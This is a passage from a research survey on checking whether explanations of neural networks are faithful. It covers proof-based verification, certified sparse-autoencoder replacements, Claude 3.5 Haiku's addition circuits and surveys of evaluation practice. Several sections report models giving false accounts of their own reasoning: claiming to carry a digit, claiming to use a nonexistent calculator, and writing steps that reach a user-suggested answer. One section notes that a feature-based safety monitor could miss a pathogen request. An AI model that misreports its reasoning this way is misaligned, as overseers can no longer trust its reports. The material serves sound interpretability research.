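A tight guarantee also doesn't show that the model follows the intended steps. A person would normally combine two permutations by following each object through the first and then the second. The $S_5$ networks instead compare positions for all 25 combinations of start and end position, and penalise the candidate answers that don't fit.

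### Testing every step of an explanation

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set conditions on the steps themselves. They divide the network and the explanation into the same number of stages. For each stage $i$ they define a translation $\alpha_i$ from the network's activations to the explanation's terms, and another, $\gamma_i$, in the opposite direction. The explanation then has to satisfy four conditions, which they call axioms:

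| | One stage at a time | All stages so far |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation predicts the network's internal state | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
| Substituting the explanation leaves the network's output unchanged | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

Component equivalence, for instance, requires that

$$P\big(\alpha_i(\text{network stage}(h)) = \text{explanation stage}(\alpha_{i-1}(h))\big) \ge 1 - \varepsilon$$

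where $h$ is the network's state before the stage and $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. This is the earlier condition for agreement between a model and its domain, with the explanation in place of the domain and some exceptions allowed. The right-hand column is necessary because errors can build up. If each of ten stages is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of them.

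Palumbo and colleagues estimate each error rate from test data and report an upper bound on the true rate with 95% confidence, so their results are not proofs.

Their main example is a small transformer that solves a logic problem called 2-SAT. A formula such as "($a$ or $b$) and ($b$ or not $c$)" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every bracket true. This one is satisfiable because it holds when $a$ is true and $b$ and $c$ are false. The network received formulas with ten brackets and up to five variables, and was right on 99.76% of the test set.

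Palumbo and colleagues concluded that the network's first block of layers reads the formula as a list of brackets. In the second block, 34 neurons respond to whether particular choices of true and false satisfy the formula, and the network answers "satisfiable" if any of these neurons is active enough. With five variables there are only 32 choices, so the network can try them all. A maker who intended the network to learn one of the much more efficient methods for 2-SAT would have to conclude that it had not.

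They compared two descriptions of the 34 neurons. In the simpler one, each neuron has a list of choices and is active if any of them satisfies the formula. The other uses decision trees, which allow some choices to make a neuron less active.

| Error rate, at most | Simple description | Decision trees |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which of the 34 neurons are active | 30.9% | 18.2% |
| Network's answer changes when the description replaces the first two stages | 0.3% | 1.3% |

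The simple description does better on the final answer but is considerably worse at predicting what happens inside the network, so a test of outputs alone would have favoured the less faithful description. Even the more faithful description is wrong about at least one neuron for up to 18% of formulas. The substitution also worked well only when the researchers set active neurons to an artificially high value. Without that, it changed between 13% and 25% of the answers.

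The error rates also depend on what counts as a match. The first stage recovered every bracket in the test formulas correctly only if we ignore the order of the two terms within a bracket, which seems fair because the order doesn't affect the meaning. The trigonometric account of modular addition is a more doubtful case. It passed when internal states counted as equal if they had the same effect on the answer, but its middle stage failed completely when the researchers compared values rounded to one decimal place.

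### Readable replacements for parts of a language model

Nobody has a complete explanation of a large language model that could go into a verifier of this kind, so researchers often study a readable replacement for part of the model, such as a sparse autoencoder or a *transcoder*. A transcoder takes the same input as a block of neurons and is trained to produce the same output through a few active features. People then read the labels of these features as an account of what the model is doing, which is reasonable only if the replacement stays close to the original.

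In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculate limits on how far the replacement's outputs can differ from the original's. They paraphrase a sentence in various ways and record the model's activations at one word. The smallest and largest values of each activation define a box. The replacement is *δ-equivalent* to the original if each of its outputs is within $\delta$ of the original's at every point in the box.

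A computer can't test infinitely many points, so it calculates with whole ranges. Suppose the original returns $h$, the replacement returns $0.9h$, and $h$ is between 1 and 2. The difference is $0.1h$, which is never more than 0.2. If we worked out the two ranges separately, 1 to 2 and 0.9 to 1.8, we could only say that the difference is at most 1.1. Ladner and Althoff's method therefore combines the two calculations before it computes the bounds. It still overestimates the difference but never underestimates it.

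For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the typical limit was below 1 at layer 1 and much higher in later layers. An automated search for bad cases also found larger differences in later layers, so the method's conservative estimates don't fully explain the increase. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder to keep the limit small reduced it by about 90% and cut the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made the autoencoder somewhat less accurate on the original sentences. The typical limit was still about 50, although the paraphrases usually changed each activation by less than 1.

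### When a synonym changes the reading

Ladner and Althoff also tested whether the features stay the same when the meaning does. They compared the 20 most active features for a sentence with those at the worst point they could find in its box. In its worst layer, GPT-2's autoencoder kept about eight or nine of the 20 when the box came from swapping one word for a synonym, and about two when it came from rewriting the whole sentence. GPT-2's autoencoder was the least stable of the nine replacements they tested, which covered five families of language model. The most stable kept about 16 in its worst layer with a single synonym.

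One example sentence is a question about how someone could culture a sample with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight most active features at the word "culture" concerned biology. Searching the box produced by changes such as replacing "someone" with "somebody" revealed a point where all four had dropped out of the top eight. A safety monitor that relied on these features could miss a request about growing a pathogen.

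The danger may be smaller than this suggests. The search could choose any point in the box, including points that don't correspond to any sentence. Some of the change may come from the language model, since GPT-2 predicted a different next word for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and a faithful replacement should change when the model does. Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the top 20 features, and they think the model's own instability is a likely reason.

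### How far each method reaches

| Method | What it establishes | For which inputs | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | The network's accuracy is at least $b$ | Every input to the task | Small one-layer networks on artificial tasks |
| Axioms | Each stage of an explanation matches the network, with an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$ | Inputs like the test data, with 95% confidence | A two-layer transformer and a one-layer transformer |
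| Certified replacements | A readable replacement differs from the original by at most $\delta$ | Every point in a box around one sentence's paraphrases | Single layers of language models with up to 2.6 billion parameters |

The methods that apply to larger models establish less about them. A small $\delta$ shows that the replacement closely matches one layer on inputs near one sentence, but not that the features are labeled correctly or that the layers together carry out any particular procedure.

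Worst-case errors grow from one layer to the next, which makes it hard to extend the guarantee to a whole language model. Gross and colleagues had the same problem in much smaller networks. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each layer separately, then checking that all its possible outputs fall inside the box of inputs already verified for the next layer. For GPT-2's autoencoder at layer 6, the box was about five times too small.

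## Comparing a language model's stated method with its computation

Anyone can ask a language model how it got an answer. The reply is usually in the familiar terms of the subject, so it is much easier to read than a map of the network's internal features. But the reply is another output of the same network, and ordinary training doesn't ensure that it matches the computation that produced the answer.

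A language model can fail in three separate ways. Its answer can be wrong, it can be right but come from a method the developers did not intend, or the model's description of its method can be false, even if the method is good.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a type of transcoder with 30 million features as a readable replacement for the model's neurons. For each question, they drew a graph showing how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They then removed the weak connections and grouped similar features by hand.

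Addition suits this method because researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They can then see, for example, whether the feature is active exactly when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths. One estimates the size of the sum. In it, a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature for that pair of digits, which activates one for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

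The features in the middle of each path work like entries in an addition table. The network needs a step like this because no single feature can detect directly from the two numbers that they sum to 5 without also responding to some wrong sums. Before its threshold, a feature adds up one contribution from each number, so its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same sum as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its total must also be positive for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which make 4 and 6.

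The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers also intervened on the original model. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, and the path for the size of the sum remained mostly intact. The intact path is better evidence against carrying than the answer is, because in the school method the tens digit depends on a carry from the units. The school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59, so the answer alone does not rule out carrying.

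The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for example, the model has to predict the year of publication. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. The model therefore uses the same small addition table both for written sums and for text where the addition is implicit.

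### The method the model described

The researchers then asked Claude for the sum, and once it had answered, they asked briefly how it got there. Claude wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and added the tens. The researchers also traced how Claude computed 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The description is partly accurate, since the model does combine the 6 and the 9 using something like a memorised table, as people do. But in the graph, the tens digit comes from an estimate of the whole sum, not from a carry.

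Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, suggests a reason. The model may learn to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people have written, but it has to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. If so, it would describe carrying the one, regardless of the method it used. This is plausible, but the researchers traced only how the model computed the answer, not how it produced its explanation.

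The model's method is fine for someone who only wants correct sums. The explanation the model gives would even help a pupil learn to add 36 and 59, because it correctly describes the school method, but it does not describe what the model did.

### What the tracing leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and the published cases are successes. Even in these, the replacement model does not fully reproduce the original, and the graph includes the difference as error terms, which affect later features but have no interpretation. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns without explaining them, so a graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved.

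Because of these gaps, the evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that there is no carry. Interventions confirmed that the paths affect the answer, but the part of the computation that the graph leaves out could include a carry. Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, and its successors may add differently or describe their methods more accurately.

### Rules of thumb and helices

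*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) describes arithmetic in language models quite differently. The study covered Pythia-6.9B, GPT-J and two sizes of Llama 3. In the smaller Llama, activation patching showed that about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5% of the neurons in those layers, were enough to produce most of the correct answers for a given operation.

Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. For 226 − 68, one neuron activates because the result is between 150 and 180, and another might activate because the first number is even. Each one slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, or passes information to later neurons that raise those scores. The right answer, 158, fits the most patterns, so it gets the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", a collection of narrow rules of thumb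 with no overall procedure.

The researchers sorted the neurons into types automatically, and 91% matched at least one type of rule. The standard for a match was fairly loose, since the questions that activated a neuron needed only a 60% overlap with those that fitted the rule. But they also tested the rules by removing every neuron of one type. This lowered accuracy on the questions that fitted the rule by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%, and had less effect on other questions.

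These models were also poorly suited to the school method. Llama 3 receives each whole number up to 1,000 as a single unit, not as separate digits. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models given one digit at a time might work differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more unified procedure in three mid-sized models. They report that these models represent numbers on a generalised helix, which combines a number's size with its position on several circles, and add them with the Clock algorithm described earlier for modular addition. They suggest that the circles improve accuracy. In preliminary tests, GPT-J's straight-line representation of size was too noisy on its own for accurate addition.

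A small calculation shows how circles could produce the two paths found in Claude. Suppose a model uses one circle that repeats every 10 numbers and another that repeats every 100:

| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Numbers at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same as 180° | all numbers ending in 5 |
| Repeats every 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

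A 10° error on the larger circle changes the result by almost 3, so a noisy reading gives only an approximate sum, such as 92. The same error on the smaller circle changes the result by less than 0.3, so the last digit is still clear.

Much of the apparent conflict therefore arises because some researchers examine neurons one at a time and find rules of thumb, while others start with how the model represents numbers and find circles. Both can be describing the same computation at different levels. A neuron that responds to even numbers could be driven by a circle that repeats every two numbers, and one that responds to results between 150 and 180 could be driven by the number's size.

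But the accounts differ on whether the rules form one algorithm. If adding angles were the whole method, moving a number around its circles should be enough to change the answer. In Feucht and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, described earlier, this generally worked, but only when they greatly strengthened the signal, so the circles are probably just part of that model's method. None of these studies found a model that used the school method.

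### Wrong answers without a wrong method

A wrong answer is also weak evidence about a model's method, because a model can follow a good procedure unreliably. *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) studies long, repetitive tasks such as arithmetic and reversing a list. It proposes that small errors in attention build up over the task, and that the model gives a wrong answer when their total crosses a threshold.

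Their formula for accuracy has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. When $q = 2$, the accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

With $r = 0.0001$, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. If errors on each digit were independent, a model with 98% accuracy at length 50 would still have about 93% accuracy at length 200. A sudden drop in accuracy can therefore come from accumulated noise, even if the model uses the same procedure throughout.

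Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1. It fitted well in most cases but failed completely in one. This is good evidence that a model that fails on long tasks may still have the right method. But the test uses only outputs, so it can't show which method a model has. They also found some evidence that models use inconsistent algorithms for arithmetic.

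Nikankin and colleagues had found something similar inside the smaller Llama 3. The questions it got wrong matched more rules of thumb on average than the ones it got right, but the neurons' total support for the correct answer was slightly weaker. The researchers had expected the wrong answers to come from questions that matched too few rules.

### When the model writes its reasoning first

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Unlike a description given afterwards, these steps can influence the answer, because the model's earlier text is part of its input. But the model can also produce an answer that doesn't depend on the steps, or write steps that lead to an answer it has already computed.

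Lindsey and colleagues found examples of both reliable and misleading written reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To find the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it was computing the square root of 64, and a graph of its computation showed that it did. When a problem required the cosine of 23,423, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a real calculation, though the researchers caution that their method could have missed one.

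In another version of the cosine problem, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The final answer was supposed to be five times the cosine, so the model worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. The true value is about 0.76, if the angle is in radians. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to write 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model changed its written steps to reach them. The researchers did not find out why the model used the suggestion.

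### Testing whether the answer depends on the written step

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied the same problem in small transformers trained only on arithmetic. Each example has a question, one written step and an answer, with all results taken as remainders after division by 97:

$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96$$

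Wang and colleagues define faithful reasoning in two ways. In the first, they compare the written step and the answer with the correct ones. In the second, they replace the number in the written step and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Suppose we change 18 to 50. A model that uses the step should answer 31, because 50 − 19 = 31. They call this *stepwise* reasoning. A model that computes the answer directly from the question will still answer 96, which they call *skip-step* reasoning.

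The second definition is the better guide to whether the written reasoning accurately reports the model's computation. The first can't be used to detect a model that writes the right step and then ignores it. It also counts some mistakes as unfaithful reasoning. If a model wrote 50 − 19 by mistake and then answered 31, the answer would be wrong but would still follow from the written step.

The researchers trained models on two million examples, randomly changing some of the numbers in the questions and written steps but keeping each final answer correct for the original question. When the written steps contained few errors, models learned stepwise reasoning. Above a certain error rate, which depended on how many errors the questions contained, models switched to skip-step reasoning because the question then predicted the answer better than the written steps did.

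When the written steps contained no errors, either method would fit the training data perfectly, yet the models learned to use the written step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simple rules, since getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the question takes two. As evidence, they found that models tolerated more errors in the written steps when the questions were harder. The result also held when the step came before the question, so text order doesn't explain it.

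A model's reasoning could also change during training. One model was trained on data with errors in 1% of the questions and 10% of the written steps. It first learned to use the steps, then became uncertain when a step disagreed with the question, and finally ignored the step. Further training made its answers more accurate but its written reasoning less faithful.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts make reasoning less faithful, but their evidence is weak. In their experiment, the written step computed the remainder of $d \times c$ after division by 38, and the shortcut questions were those where $c$ was 0, 2 or 19. They again changed $d$ and counted how often the answer stayed the same. But anything multiplied by 0 is 0, and multiplying by 19 gives only two possible remainders. Even a model that always used the written step would therefore keep the same answer about 52% of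 the time on these questions.

The experiments also cover only one written step and ordinary training on text. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained by rewarding correct final answers, a method many developers use for current reasoning models. Such a reward alone encourages a model to use the steps it writes only if using them makes the answer more accurate.

### Judging a step from the computation behind it

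In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to detect mistakes in a model's written reasoning by analysing graphs like those used for Claude. They replaced the neuron blocks in Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders and drew a graph for each step the modified model wrote. They summarised each graph with statistics, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step was correct.

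They tested it on true-or-false logic, multi-step arithmetic, and GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The table shows the AUC, where guessing gives 0.5:

| Classifier trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Arithmetic | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| All three | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

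The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods missed. Those methods used the model's confidence in its output or simpler measurements of its activations. But a classifier trained on one kind of task usually did poorly on another, so it had not learned a general sign of bad reasoning. Training on all three tasks mostly solved this for arithmetic and word problems, but the classifier was then being tested on kinds of tasks it had trained on.

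False alarms would also be a problem in practice. When set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, the classifier also wrongly flagged 37% of the correct steps in arithmetic and 80% in GSM8K. The paper says the method takes too much computation for routine use and presents it as a way to study errors.

In one case, they used it to find and correct a mistake. For $7 \times ((5 + 9) + 7)$, the model correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14, but then multiplied by 7 before adding 7 and got 105. The classifier flagged that step, and the graph contained an unusually active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model added 7 first and reached the right answer, 147. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two cases show that the features could affect the result, but they don't show how often such repairs would work.

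Zhao and colleagues' classifier predicts whether a step is correct, not whether the model computed it as written. If a model wrote that it had carried the 1 and got 95, a perfect classifier would accept the step even if the model had used the two paths found in Claude. Checking for false reports of how the model computed an answer therefore requires a different test.

### Training a model to report its own method

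Researchers could try to train models to describe their own computations accurately. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists models that interpret themselves as one of six research directions in the field, and includes ways to validate the models' reports. A related approach, LatentQA, fine-tunes a language model to describe activations in words.

It is hard to know which reports to reward. For 36 + 59, people judging by how sensible a report sounds would probably prefer the false account of carrying to a true one about estimating the sum near 92. They would have to trace the computation first to know which report to reward. They could start with questions for which researchers have already traced the computation, then test the model's reports on new questions by intervening on the steps it describes. For example, if a model's report that it carried a 1 is true, researchers should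 be able to find that carry in its activations, remove it, and see the answer fall from 95 to 85.

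## How often researchers carry out these checks

Surveys suggest that many researchers judge explanations by how sensible they sound, though every survey has limits that make its figures uncertain.

### What papers claim to test

For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each of 617 papers on explaining models claimed to do. The papers came from three leading machine-learning conferences and mostly date from 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, and 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study.

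The 56% includes any paper that claimed to test faithfulness, whether or not the test was sound. The question also didn't define faithfulness, so a paper could count even if it only compared outputs. But about half the papers claimed to study models that are readable by design, and the researchers may have thought a test unnecessary. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that such models need the same tests as any other, because "readable by design" is itself a claim that needs verifying.

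Moshkovitz and colleagues checked 25 of Gemini's answers by hand and agreed with 22. Twenty-five answers are too few to estimate the error rate for any single question, and that rate matters most for rare practices. If Gemini wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of papers without a user study, the reported share of papers with a user study would be about 12% even if there were none.

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) covers 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. A third relied only on individual examples that looked convincing, though this share was falling. Another 58% measured something, but not necessarily faithfulness. Some measured only how short the explanations were.

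### Tests with people

Estimates of how many papers include a user study differ enormously:

| Survey | Papers | How the researchers counted | Share with a user study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 from twelve computer science conferences, 2014–2020 | Read each paper | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences, mostly 2023–2024 | Language model | 11% |
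| Same team, extra check | Smaller samples from a vision and a language conference, 2025 | Language model | 19% and 20% |
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database, over about a decade | Keyword search, then reading | 0.7% |

The last figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched titles and abstracts for papers on explaining AI. Only 253 of these papers also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback", and 128 of those reported a study with people.

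But the 0.7% is best treated as a minimum. The search terms did not include "user study", which is probably the most common name for such a test, and the search missed papers that mentioned their study only in the main text. Suh and colleagues point out that even if they had missed nine studies out of ten, the share would still be only 7%. The other surveys found shares above 7%, though in a narrower group of conferences.

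Many of the studies they found were weak. Thirteen papers did not say how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Others only asked participants whether they found the system explainable. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, warn that users are more satisfied with most explanations, correct or not, than with none. A more informative study would compare the real explanation with a placebo that contains no information about the model.

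### What practitioners do, and why they skip checks

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods on trained models. They asked how each person had checked that the explanations in a recent project were correct, and allowed more than one answer:

| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Compared them with expert knowledge | 44.1% | 15 |
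| Made sanity checks relevant to the subject | 38.2% | 13 |
| Used a quantitative measure | 35.3% | 12 |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% | 4 |
| Did not check, but expected them to be correct because they matched expectations | 14.7% | 5 |
| Did not check, and was not sure they were correct | 8.8% | 3 |

The last two rows make up the 23.5% who did not test their explanations. The five people who trusted their expectations were informally comparing the explanation with what someone already believed, as the 15 in the top row did with an expert.

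The sample had only 34 people, about 71% of them from universities. Even if it had been random, the true share who compare explanations with expert knowledge could plausibly be between 29% and 61%.

The respondents reported what had made the work difficult, though nobody asked them directly why they had skipped a check. The most relevant difficulty, reported by 44.1%, was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality. Others had trouble fitting the methods into their existing work (38.2%), lacked computing resources or data (29.4%), or did not know how to choose a method's settings (26.5%). Respondents more often chose methods because they were easy to use (52.9%) or popular (47.1%) than because rigorous research supported them (29.4%).

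Suh and colleagues found other reasons why papers had no human test. Some authors considered their system explainable by design. Others had only trained it on data from people or compared its output with human labels.

Comparing explanations with expert opinion may also be common because it serves a social purpose. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. They found that explaining a model often involved people in different roles comparing their ideas of how it worked, partly to build trust in one another. Talking with an expert serves this purpose even if it is a poor test of the explanation.

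### What agreement with an expert can show

Agreement with human explanations is also the most common measure in published work. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, report from Nauta and colleagues' data that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative test used it.

What agreement or disagreement means depends on whether the explanation is faithful:

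| | Expert agrees | Expert disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful explanation** | The model uses evidence the expert accepts, at least in the cases examined. *Example: the neural network that relied on the horse* | The model uses a shortcut or an unfamiliar but valid method, or the expert is wrong. *Example: the classifier that relied on the copyright tag* |
| **Unfaithful explanation** | False reassurance. *Example: Claude's report that it "carried the 1"* | Possible false alarm. *Example: the heat maps in which Adebayo and colleagues saw a hospital tag highlighted although the model ignored it* |

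An expert's opinion can establish whether an explanation is convincing, but not whether it is faithful to how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need one. They consider convincing but unfaithful explanations potentially the most dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction.

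How much we learn when an expert agrees with a model's explanation depends on whether the explanation method is faithful. Suppose a model is equally likely to use the intended evidence or a shortcut. Suppose also that, with a faithful method, the expert agrees 90% of the time when the model uses the intended evidence and 10% of the time when it uses a shortcut. Agreement then raises the probability that the model uses the intended evidence from 50% to 90%. If the method instead always highlights what people expect to see, and the expert agrees 90% of the time in both cases, agreement leaves the probability at 50%. If we consider the two kinds of method equally likely, agreement raises it to only 64%.

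Using agreement to choose between explanation methods makes the problem worse, because it favours methods whose explanations sound right. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that it also penalises faithful explanations of models that work in unexpected ways. A method that correctly revealed the copyright tag would get a low score. Jin and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that hid the unfair features of a bail-decision model increased 47 law students' trust in it.

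The order of the checks matters for the same reason. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a proposed framework for medical AI, tests whether explanations are consistent, then whether they match experts' annotations, and then whether they reflect the model's reasoning. Anyone following this order could reject a method that correctly reveals a shortcut, because its explanations don't match the annotations, before testing whether they are faithful. It would be safer to test faithfulness first. Experts could then compare faithful explanations with the intended solution, which they are well placed to do.

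Even then, one expert's explanation may be too narrow a standard. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects that researchers usually compare a language model's explanation of its own answer with a single human explanation, although several may be valid. For example, there are two ways to calculate a falling ball's speed.

### When a missing user study matters

User studies measure whether an explanation helps people, not whether it is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they could recognize wrong answers from the highlighted punctuation, even though the highlights would be unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

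The shortage of user studies is a smaller problem for research on mechanisms. The relevant evidence that a circuit computes velocity comes from interventions on the circuit, and a survey of users would add little. Suh and colleagues accept such an exception for work on scientific discovery and on how systems function, though they believe it covers only a small minority of papers. A claim that an explanation will help doctors needs to be tested with doctors. Such tests are rare. Only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found involved experts in the subject, or about 5% of all the papers.

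Informal methods can also find problems sooner than a rigorous programme would. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and 32.4% said they had helped moderately. These figures may be too high, because people who found explanations useful were probably more willing to respond, and earlier research found that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand.

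Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider the argument that deep learning itself advanced through trial and error, with theory coming later. They reply that deep learning researchers could clearly measure progress by the accuracy of predictions, while research on explanations has no equivalent measure. This is a good reason not to accept an explanation just because it seems useful, but a weaker objection to using informal methods to look for leads, as the researchers who found the copyright tag did.

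### Unstated assumptions in studies of mechanisms

Researchers who intervene on networks run a stronger kind of test, but they often don't state what the test assumes. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. They checked whether each paper stated the conditions under which its results would identify the proposed mechanism as the cause of the behaviour. None had a section on these conditions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some measure, such as the effect of patching, as support for a causal claim without stating the conditions. Only two clearly separated the score from the conditions, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

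Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, and a single person classified them. In a larger audit, two people classified 30 papers and found the same substitution in 19 to 26 of them, depending on how the researchers settled disagreements. None of the 30 appeared to have a section on assumptions, but the two people saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely mention such a section, so this finding adds little to the result for the first ten.

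The omission can have consequences. Earlier papers had assumed, without saying so, that a sparse autoencoder recovers the network's own basic features. Lin and Liu cite a study that casts doubt on this assumption, because about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model.

### Proposed reporting rules

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a checklist of five questions for papers about explanations:

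1. Does the paper define precisely what the explanation should achieve, and for whom?
2. Could an experiment show that its main claim is false?
3. Does it test faithfulness in a way that suits this aim?
4. Does it describe a concrete use?
5. Does it test the explanation in that use, with people where possible?

The second question is the most valuable for checking a mechanism, because a researcher who has to name a result that would refute the explanation can't rely on a test that almost any explanation would pass. The third is less valuable, since more than half of recent papers could already claim to pass it.

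Lin and Liu's rules apply only to papers that make causal claims. Researchers should state in the abstract that the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they should list their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. For the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences with a name, one assumption is that patching does not activate a parallel route that is normally inactive. Researchers would have to test for such a route or describe what evidence would reveal one.

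*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) suggests a check for each common mistake. For example, researchers who might have picked favourable examples should test random ones and report failures, and everyone should run their method on a null model. The paper also calls for a public platform where people can post replications, negative results and criticisms after publication. It cites the dispute over networks that combine permutations as evidence that the field needs better auditing. The platform would need many researchers to contribute, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet recruited them.

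Some researchers worry that rules like these would discourage new approaches, or that authors would fill in the required sections without much thought. Lan and colleagues therefore want only minimal rules that anyone can challenge with evidence, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. Lin and Liu ask reviewers to judge whether the stated assumptions and tests have real content, which is harder than checking that a section exists. In their own audit, the two people who judged how far each of the 30 papers disclosed its assumptions agreed on only 57% of the papers.
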